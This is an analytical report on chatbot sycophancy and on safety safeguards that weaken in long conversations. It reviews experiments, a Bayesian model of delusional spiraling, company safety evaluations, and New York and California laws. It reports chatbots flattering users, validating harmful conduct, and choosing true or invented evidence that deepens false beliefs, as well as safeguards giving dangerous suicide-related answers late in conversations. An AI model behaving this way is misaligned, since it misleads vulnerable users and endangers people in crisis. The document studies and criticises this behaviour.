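OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. It had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to judge whether it was ready, so the check had the same bias it needed to detect. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and treat personality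 problems as grounds for blocking a release.

Adam Raine died two weeks before this update, so it cannot have caused what ChatGPT wrote to him. Sycophancy also persisted after the rollback. The April version was an extreme case of a behavior that researchers have measured in every major developer's models.

### Praise, agreement and validation

Praise is the most visible kind of sycophancy, as when a chatbot calls an ordinary school poem brilliant. A chatbot can also agree with a false claim, such as a user's insistence that Nice is the capital of France, which anyone can check. A third kind is validation of the user's own conduct, feelings or view of a situation, and often there is no way to look up whether the user deserves it.

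A chatbot can contradict a user and still be sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and gets the reply, "You did what's right for you". A test of factual agreement would score this reply as independent because it contradicts the user's statement, but the reply still tells the user what they hoped to hear. The researchers call this social sycophancy.

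Validation also doesn't have to sound warm. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply contained no praise and no checkable falsehood.

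### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They collected 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deception or self-harm. They also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. Another language model then labeled whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done.

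On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure combines the advice requests with the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by construction, so it almost certainly means 49 percentage points, not a relative increase of about half. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes. When users described a harmful action, the models affirmed it 47% of the time.

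The 47% counts only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model meant 1,432 replies to the 6,560 harmful statements. It is therefore not the share of all the harmful statements that the models endorsed. Every poster in the Reddit comparison was in the wrong according to the forum, so an adviser who disagreed with the forum at random would also side with some of them. This biases the comparison somewhat, but random disagreement would not produce a rate of 51%, and the researchers got similar results when they replaced the forum's verdicts with those of online crowdworkers.

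### What sycophantic advice did to people

The same team ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum and read a single, randomly assigned reply that either affirmed their conduct or told them they were in the wrong. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

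Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, such as by apologizing. The table compares those who got sycophantic advice with those who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
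| Imagined dispute, adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, but half a point after one short conversation is not trivial. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

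People rated the sycophantic replies that misled them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and were 13% more inclined to return. According to the Stanford account, they also described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. A company that trains its chatbot on user satisfaction or measures success by return visits therefore has a reason to keep it sycophantic.

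In the experiment with 801 people, the researchers told half the participants that a reply came from a person and half that the same text came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse, but the label made no significant difference to how much sycophancy changed their judgment or their willingness to make amends. This matters for laws that rely on telling users they are talking to a machine, although a label on one reply differs from a reminder repeated over hours of use, and an experiment of this size could miss a small protective effect. A warm, human-like style also made no significant difference to these judgments, which suggests that making a chatbot colder would not by itself make its advice safer.

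The researchers compared validation with disapproval. They had no neutral group, because participants often read neutral replies as approval, and no group that received no advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than validation making them less so. The researchers also measured only intentions, immediately after the experiments, and did not follow up to see whether participants apologized.

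### Evidence that ordinary AI advice does not polarize

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included the missing comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone or after a chat with one of two models, an ordinary one or one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

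The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. The more sycophantic model weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than having no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected AI advice to push people apart. They argue that people converged because even slanted advice contains useful information, and because many users expect some slant and allow for it.

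This is good evidence against the idea that every sycophantic chat makes people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about personal conflicts, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few outside facts to contribute, and it reveals little about users who return to the same belief for weeks. A few of the 1,500 people could also have been coming to serious harm without it showing in the average.

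The two studies also had different results on what users want. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophancy. But the studies made different comparisons. People may like a chatbot that agrees with them better than one that tells them off, and still be put off by more flattery than they are used to.

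### Are newer models less sycophantic?

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero for sycophancy on several older tests of whether a model gives way to a user's stated opinion, so these tests can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. But a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, validated the user in 80% of its replies to open-ended questions when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, compared with 30% for humans. This difference is a warning sign but not a reliable estimate, because the test had only ten questions and the gap amounts to five replies.

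Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest measurement of sycophancy. They sent 60 opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in their experiment, and they found no upward trend.

Sycophancy also varies with the kind of request. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of three generations of Google's Gemini models, found an average sycophancy score of 3.27 when users sought ego validation and 1.72 when they proposed something unethical. A simple instruction in the system prompt lowered the ego score to 1.28, and simple instructions worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures. Operators can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably without retraining a model.

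Most researchers test models through the developer interface (API), which may lack the app's system prompt and the user's saved memories. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the API and the app using the same 1,000 Reddit posts and found that sycophancy differed between them. A model's score in a paper may therefore not match how the model behaves in the app.

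### How repeated agreement can produce a delusion

None of these experiments produced a delusion, and no ethics board would allow one designed to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model instead. Its simulated user reasons perfectly from the evidence she believes she has. If even she can spiral into a false belief, faulty reasoning is not necessary for the spiral.

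The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is that they are, but the user starts undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions at random, in proportion to her current confidence. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood, since real evidence is mixed.
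3. The chatbot picks a reply. With a fixed probability, which measures how sycophantic it is, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents evidence if it has to. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates her confidence, on the assumption that the chatbot chose its evidence impartially.

The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The user multiplies the odds of a belief by how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. A reply that supports the false belief has a probability of 3/5 if the belief is true and 2/5 if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, so each such reply multiplies the odds by 1.5. A reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5, so the total change in the odds depends only on how many more replies support the false belief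 than the truth.

| Net confirmations of the false belief | Odds in its favor | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

An unsuspecting user who starts at 50% confidence therefore passes 99% after 12 net confirmations. Chandra and colleagues call reaching 99% a catastrophic spiral because someone that confident might act dangerously on the belief, for instance by canceling a vaccination.

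With an impartial chatbot, 12 net confirmations of a falsehood are very unlikely, because three reports in five support the truth. Sycophancy changes this by making each reply depend on what the user already thinks. Chandra and colleagues cite sycophancy rates of 50 to 70% for leading models. At a rate of 60%, the next reply to an undecided user has a 46% chance of supporting the falsehood, so on average the conversation still leads toward the truth. After one unlucky confirmation, her confidence in the falsehood rises to 60%, and the chance that the next reply supports it rises to 52%. At 88% confidence, the chance is 69%. The conversation now tends to reinforce her error, although the chatbot isn't programmed to persuade her of anything.

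The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies caused significantly more catastrophic spirals than an impartial one. A chatbot that was always sycophantic led half of the simulated users to the false belief. The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer, so false information does not explain the whole effect.

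### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues found that stopping the chatbot from inventing things made spirals rarer but did not end them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which truths to report. A single piece of evidence supports the falsehood 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of two pieces does so is 64%. A chatbot that always looks for the confirming piece can therefore use only true statements to mislead a user who already leans the wrong way.

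Another remedy is to warn users. The researchers gave their simulated user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works and let her estimate during the conversation how sycophantic this one was. Her risk was much lower than the unsuspecting user's at every level of sycophancy, but it was still significantly above the baseline for an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to spot and she stopped relying on the chatbot. Moderate sycophancy is harder to deal with because the chatbot is sometimes informative, so she would lose useful information by ignoring it.

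When the remedies were combined, the forewarned user was unexpectedly more vulnerable to a truthful sycophant than to one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions appear in the case reports, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Experimental work on warnings includes a 2026 paper by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, which *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites.

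The model shows that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral under certain assumptions, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose the probabilities for convenience, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend on them. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult, and she treats every reply as fresh evidence even if it repeats an earlier one. She also starts at even odds, though few people would give even odds that they live in a simulation. Someone who began at one in 1,000 would need 29 net confirmations, and would voice the belief so rarely that a sycophantic chatbot would seldom confirm it. The model therefore fits a person who already half believes something much better than a person who never considered it, and the case reports are consistent with this.

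Chandra and colleagues present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. This is debatable, because a stubborn person who ignores chatbots altogether would be safer than the ideal reasoner despite reasoning worse.

### What the flattery clauses cover

*Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), the text of Article 48, bans several features, including those that "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The article defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. The ban applies "at any point" in an interaction, so on a literal reading one flattering sentence would violate it. California's Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's text, requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" but does not mention sycophancy. Washington also limits flattery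 toward minors. None of these rules is in force yet.

All of these rules can cover lavish praise, but they differ in whether they cover the forms of sycophancy that research connects with harm. Suppose a 16-year-old asks whether it was wrong to spread a rumor about a friend, and a chatbot answers that the action seems to stem from a genuine need for fairness. California's clause probably does not cover this reply, because the reply contains no excessive praise. New York's clause might, since researchers call this behavior "sycophancy", but a court could adopt the word's everyday meaning, which suggests fawning. Researchers also disagree on the term's scope. Shapira and colleagues limit it to endorsing a false belief, which would exclude most advice about personal quarrels. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad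 or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

Agreement with a false belief fits the word in New York's law better than any other form of sycophancy, because researchers agree on that meaning. California's list of forbidden conduct doesn't directly address it. A chatbot could confirm a teenager's belief in a secret mathematical breakthrough without offering praise, claiming to be conscious or discouraging breaks.

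California can also reach sycophancy through the risk assessments it requires before release. These must cover "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm" to a child. The published cases make delusions reinforced by a chatbot a foreseeable harm of this kind. The operator must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require behavioral audits for sycophancy before release, and California's assessments come close to that. But the assessments only have to cover severe harm, so they can leave out smaller effects, such as a child becoming slightly more self-righteous after each quarrel.

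The hardest case for both states' laws is a chatbot that says only true things but chooses the ones that favor the user's opinion. Their clauses concern what a chatbot outputs or does, and each of these replies may look like a fair answer. The bias shows only when someone compares many replies or asks how the chatbot would have answered a user with the opposite opinion.

### Adults and sycophancy

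Sycophancy also harms adults. Brooks, Torres and Stein-Erik Soelberg were in their forties and fifties, and the people whose judgment shifted in the Science experiments were adults too. Yet no state's chatbot law gives adults a right to an unsycophantic chatbot. Adults get the protections written for children only if a New York operator has not checked their age or a California operator extends those protections to everyone. Otherwise, an operator could use a system prompt to reduce sycophancy for minors and leave the chatbot unchanged for verified adults.

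State attorneys general are trying to fill this gap with general consumer protection law. In December 2025 a bipartisan group wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). ContentGrip's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI, Google, and others* reports that the officials called some chatbot replies "sycophantic and delusional" and warned that such replies might break existing state law. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) lists sycophancy among the subjects the states are asking about.

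The eight states that sued OpenAI in October allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that ChatGPT can reinforce delusional thinking, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, which mostly concern minors.

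These suits could protect adults, but the states have yet to prove their case. They allege in part that OpenAI misled consumers about safety. A company could answer that claim by describing its product more honestly, without making its chatbot any less agreeable. Three of the eight states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have enacted chatbot laws, but none of these laws limits flattery.

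## Why do safeguards weaken in long conversations, and do time and memory limits help?

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT refers a user to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but gives a dangerous answer many messages later.

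The two autumn laws limit memory for minors, and California's also caps use at one hour per session and two hours a day. These limits reduce how much can go wrong, but they do little about safeguards that weaken within one conversation. Memory limits also carry a risk, because a chatbot that doesn't retain a damaging conversation may lose the information that the user was suicidal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported since

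A week after the August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. By late October, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. When users in long conversations asked for suicide or self-harm instructions, the October version of GPT-5 was safer than the August version, and its safety held up better as the conversation went on. This comparison is the most direct evidence in OpenAI's reports that safeguards degrade, because it concerns how safety changes with conversation length.

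The 95% figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not say whether it counts single replies or whole conversations, which makes a large difference. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so any such score depends partly on whose judgment the grading follows.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reported tests in which a simulated user adapts to the chatbot's replies and tries to draw out unsafe ones. In conversations about self-harm, 84.2% of GPT-5.1 Instant's messages complied with OpenAI's policies. The share rose to 97.6% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 92.4% for GPT-5.3 and 91.3% for GPT-5.5. Most real users aren't trying to break the safeguards, so they should see fewer failures. The scores combine early and late messages, so they don't show whether failures became more common as the conversations went on. In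 September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context rather than from an explicit request.

Anthropic has published separate scores for single messages and for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also had newer models take over partway through real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and measured how often the newer models recovered.

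| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Appropriate conduct in multi-turn scenarios | Recovery in an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models look almost equally safe on single messages but differ by 30 percentage points or more in longer conversations, so a regulator who saw only the single-message scores would miss most of the difference between them. The multi-turn test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, which makes it harder to pass at any length. The drop from single-message to multi-turn scores therefore doesn't measure how much safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

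Anthropic's later scores are not directly comparable with these. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model scored 94% in multi-turn suicide and self-harm tests, up from 64% for Opus 4.6, and attributes the rise to updated graders. A changed test could also explain why Opus 4.6 scored so far below its predecessor's 86%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become somewhat worse at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt in its own app had largely fixed this. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests but gave bad replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models.

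Companies ran all of these tests on their own products. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, independently tested Claude with memory on and off. It found that Claude kept offering crisis resources even when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

### Degradation, or just more chances to fail?

Even if a safeguard doesn't weaken, a long conversation can go wrong through exposure, because more risky turns give the safeguard more chances to fail. Risky turns are messages to which an unsafe reply could do harm. Suppose a safeguard has a 99% chance of working on each risky turn, independent of the others. The chance that it works on 200 in a row is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the user has about an 87% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

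With degradation, the failure rate itself rises. Suppose it starts at 1% and climbs steadily to 3% by the 200th turn. The table compares the two cases for one long conversation and for the same 200 risky turns spread over ten new conversations.

| Failure rate | How the user has the 200 turns | Expected unsafe replies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | One conversation | 2.0 | 87% |
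| Stays at 1% | Ten new conversations | 2.0 | 87% |
| Rises from 1% to 3% | One conversation | 4.0 | 98% |
| Rises from 1% to 3% | Ten new conversations | 2.2 | 89% |

Starting a new conversation helps only if the safeguard degrades over a long one, in which case it prevents nearly all of the extra failures. Limiting total use and improving the safeguard both help whether or not it degrades. A safeguard that works 99.9% of the time would reduce the 87% to 18%.

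So a terrible reply on turn 180 is not, by itself, evidence that the safeguard degraded. A tester would have to send the same risky message early in some conversations and late in others, and compare how often the safeguard fails. The family's account of the Raine case can't separate degradation from greater exposure either, because Adam's exposure rose as his conversations accumulated.

A score averaged over messages doesn't show how failures are spread across conversations. If each reply in OpenAI's test had an independent 91.3% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with ten replies would have a 60% chance of containing at least one unacceptable reply. In practice, failures probably cluster, because one bad reply can make another more likely. Most conversations might then contain no failures and a few might contain many, which is worse for the people in those few.

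### Four possible mechanisms

The first proposed explanation is that models get most of their safety training on short conversations, so they have less practice at behaving safely late in long ones. Developers have good reason to train this way, because a person can judge a single reply in a minute but needs far longer to judge a conversation of 200 messages. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation, since its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and improved in long ones after it worked on the problem. But the company changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change caused the improvement. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their safety training used short or long conversations.

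Early instructions may also lose influence. When a language model calculates the next token, it gives the earlier tokens in the context window weights that add up to 100%. A system prompt of 500 tokens makes up half of a window with 1,000 tokens but only 1% of a window with 50,000. Models can learn to give instructions extra weight, so the influence of instructions need not shrink as fast as their share of the text. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some experimental support for a loss of influence. It reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behavior in line for longer. That work involved a model carrying out long tasks on its own, so the finding may not fully apply to a teenager talking about a breakup.

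Anthropic put its June 2026 fix in the system prompt, so the fix works only as long as the prompt keeps its influence. That prompt is part of Anthropic's app, so a company that uses the model to build a companion has to write its own instructions.

A third explanation is that the model continues the pattern of the conversation. The chatbot's earlier replies are in the context window, and a model trained to predict text tends to produce more of the same. If it has already discussed a suicide method as fiction, another reply of that kind fits the conversation better than a sudden refusal. Anthropic says this is why its recovery test is hard, and compares the model's task to steering a ship that is already moving. OpenAI uses the same idea to create hard test cases. According to its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1, its offline tests are typically very long conversations that already contain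 bad replies from past models.

The recovery test comes closest to an experiment on this mechanism, because the testers control the history that the model sees. Opus 4.1 recovered in only 36% of the suicide and self-harm conversations, but Opus 4.5 recovered in 91%, which suggests that developers can largely overcome the problem. When Anthropic ran a similar test with older conversations that might contain sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training emphasized pushback, which users sometimes found excessive. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so the sycophancy scores are not directly comparable with those for suicide and self-harm. Neither test included a control in which the same final message follows a well-handled conversation, so we don't know how many failures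 the bad history caused.

Stored memories could carry a pattern into a new session. If a chatbot has saved a note that the user is a misunderstood genius, the next conversation starts with that idea in its context window. OpenAI suspected that memory sometimes worsened the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. This explanation is plausible, but it has the weakest support of the four explanations. A convincing experiment would give some users a chatbot with memory and others the same chatbot without it, then compare how well the safeguards work after several weeks.

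### Four weeks with the same chatbot

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how a chatbot's replies change over several weeks. They analyzed 386 conversations in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with persistent memory and a minimal system prompt. They also studied 145 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, but these could not show change over time.

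Another language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, including distress over outside events, internal distress, requests for help and statements of belief. It sorted the chatbot's replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions, agreement with a belief, and a combined category for setting boundaries, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere. Its labels matched two researchers' labels about as well as theirs matched each other's, though it missed many replies in the combined category.

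The team then estimated the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the hidden reward that would best explain a system's observed choices. Overall, the estimates were close to simple counts of how often each reply occurred, so the results do not depend heavily on assuming a hidden reward.

When users expressed internal distress, the chance that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. It fell by 6.5 points a week when the distress was over outside events. In conversations about internal distress, the share of replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by almost 4 points a week. Boundary-setting made up 55% of this rise, referrals 37% and pushback 8%.

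Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement, in which the chatbot hands distressed users off instead of exploring or challenging what they say. They found no measurable change in the mix of user messages that would explain it. But memory could be a more innocent explanation, because a chatbot that already knows about a user's divorce has less reason to ask what is wrong. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the chatbot had memory in every week and there was no comparison group without it.

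The study is good evidence that test results from a first conversation may not hold in the fourth, but not that safeguards collapse. The crisis provisions in every state's law call for more referrals, and fewer questions are at worst a decline in the quality of support. Because the study compares conversations from different weeks, it does not show what happens between the first and the hundredth message of one conversation. GPT-4.1 is also several generations behind the models that ChatGPT uses now.

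In a more worrying exploratory result, users with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness were 27 percentage points less likely than others to get a follow-up question when they described distress over outside events. The groups were small, and the researchers treat the comparison as tentative. If the result holds up, the users at greatest risk are the least likely to be asked more about this kind of distress.

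### How much conversation fits into an hour

California's caps come from the statute's default settings. The companies' tests and the study by Chu and colleagues measured length in messages, conversations or weeks, so they don't show what happens after an hour. As a rough estimate, someone who types 40 words a minute needs 30 seconds to write a 20-word message and about another 30 to read a 120-word reply. At that pace, an hour allows 60 exchanges and the daily limit allows 120. Teenagers who send short messages could easily double this.

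Most conversations would end before the cap. In the data from Chu and colleagues, the median conversation had 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and Replika, and 32 with Character.AI. A few very long conversations raised Replika's average to 564 turns. The caps would therefore mostly affect a small group of very heavy users, which is sensible if that group bears most of the risk.

For these users, the daily cap reduces exposure. Adam Raine averaged 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, according to his family, so a two-hour limit would have cut his time by almost half. Suppose that a child in crisis has one exchange a minute, that one exchange in ten is risky, and that the safeguard works 99% of the time. Over 30 days, 3.7 hours a day would lead to about 6.7 unsafe replies on average, and two hours a day to 3.6. The cap helps, but the child would still have a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.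 If the operator instead improved the safeguard to 99.9% without limiting hours, the expected number would be about 0.7.

The one-hour session limit does less to prevent degradation than it appears to, because degradation depends on what is in the context window, and ending a session does not by itself clear it. The text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy limits "a single continuous usage session" but does not set a minimum break or require the next session to start with a new conversation. If the product lets a child reopen the old conversation after a short pause, the model receives the same long history, including any bad replies. A break may still help the child by giving them time to sleep, calm down or talk to someone.

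The daily total also covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who runs out of time can open a competitor's app. Parents can raise or remove the limits only if their account is linked to the child's. The provision has no exception for a child who reaches the limit during a crisis, so operators will have to make sure that the session does not simply cut off when the child needs a referral.

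### California's memory rules

Adam's Law requires operators to disable persistent memory by default, which prevents a chatbot from carrying a harmful pattern into the next conversation. For children under 16, only a parent can switch it on. The rules for 16- and 17-year-olds are less clear, because one clause requires operators to disable memory, while the next appears to let them provide it by default to this age group if they have "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of their child safety measures.

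This is an unusually direct reference to a failure mode that researchers and companies have described. Operators can meet the law's condition either by preventing memory from recalling, reinforcing or extending earlier conversations on topics they have identified as high-risk, or by using technical controls backed by research, including "limits on multiturn conversations." With the second option, operators could address the weakening of safeguards directly, for example by starting a new conversation after a certain number of messages.

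The condition applies only when an operator wants to turn memory on by default for older teenagers. An operator that leaves memory off has no duty under this clause to control degradation in a single long conversation. The clause also doesn't cover a 13-year-old whose parent has switched memory on, who is probably at least as vulnerable as an older teenager. The operator's general risk assessment might cover both cases, but only if the operator identifies degradation as a risk of a harm the law covers.

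Older teenagers may also return to stored conversations without this counting as persistent memory, provided the operator does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile of them. A student can therefore resume work on an essay, but a 16-year-old can also continue the same troubled conversation for weeks, which is the situation Anthropic's recovery test was built to imitate. The allowance does not cover younger children, so reopening an old conversation may itself count as memory for them, which would make the default considerably stricter.

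"Effective" will be hard to apply without a way to measure it. An operator could test the same risky messages with an empty memory, with a typical user's memory and with memories from a badly handled conversation. If the safeguards fail equally often in all three cases, the guardrails are keeping memory from weakening the safeguards. Adam's Law does not require this test or set a passing score.

### New York's rule and suicide disclosures

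New York has no time caps, but its memory rule is stricter in one respect. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired from the user more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. A parent cannot waive the rule. To comply, an operator would have to remove every such detail from old conversations or start each session with an empty context window. Starting with an empty window is easier and would also undo any degradation from earlier sessions.

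New York's rule does not cover everything that can keep a harmful pattern going. Allan Brooks's supposed mathematical discovery and Jacob Irwin's theory of faster-than-light travel were not obviously matters of health or personal life. A chatbot could remember a New York teenager's similar theory and return to it every day. California's default would prevent this because it turns off memory of all subjects. New York's rule also allows a single session to last many hours, with everything from the last twelve hours still available to the model.

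More seriously, New York's law could keep a chatbot from recognizing a suicide risk. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many tablets of a common painkiller are in a large package. The question looks ordinary on its own. A chatbot that can draw on Monday's conversation can recognize the danger, decline to give details and ask how she is. But her statement is information about her mental health from a previous session, so the law, read literally, prohibits the chatbot from using it.

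California's Adam's Law avoids this result by excluding "information necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory, so an operator may keep and use the disclosure even when memory is off. New York's text has no such exception.

ChatGPT already has a feature of this kind. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, apart from its ordinary memory, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, the company's changes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In reviews, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance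 and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

These are internal results, and OpenAI gave no starting scores. An improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%. The result also reflects both the summaries and the training that taught ChatGPT to use them. Still, it supports the view that some memory makes a chatbot safer. So does a related improvement of 50% within long single conversations, where the model had previously failed to connect a later request with earlier warning signs. A shorter memory would have made that problem worse.

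Operators have some ways to protect a suicidal teenager without breaking New York's rule. They could treat every question from a minor about medication doses with great caution, which requires no memory but would frustrate many children with ordinary questions. They could also contact a parent or alert a human reviewer outside the conversation after the first disclosure, since the law restricts features that operate during an interaction with the user. The chatbot can also respond to anything the teenager repeats on Tuesday. But a hidden note or a more sensitive classifier setting that changes Tuesday's replies would use Monday's disclosure, even if the chatbot never mentioned it.

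The older Article 47 gives operators only a weak argument for an exception. The new law leaves that article and its crisis protocol in force, but an operator can run the protocol one message at a time. The two laws do not clearly conflict, so a court would have little reason to read an exception into the newer one. A court might still hesitate to punish a company for remembering that a child was suicidal, because the law is meant to protect minors. Few companies will want to rely on that when civil penalties run up to $25,000 per violation.

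The problem will also affect adults whose age a New York operator has not checked. If such an adult disclosed suicidal thoughts last week, the law bars the chatbot from using that information too. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law and could explain how it applies to safety notes, but a rule probably could not permit what the statute forbids. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding California's exception.

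## Do the laws reach persona drift, role-play and simulated relationships?

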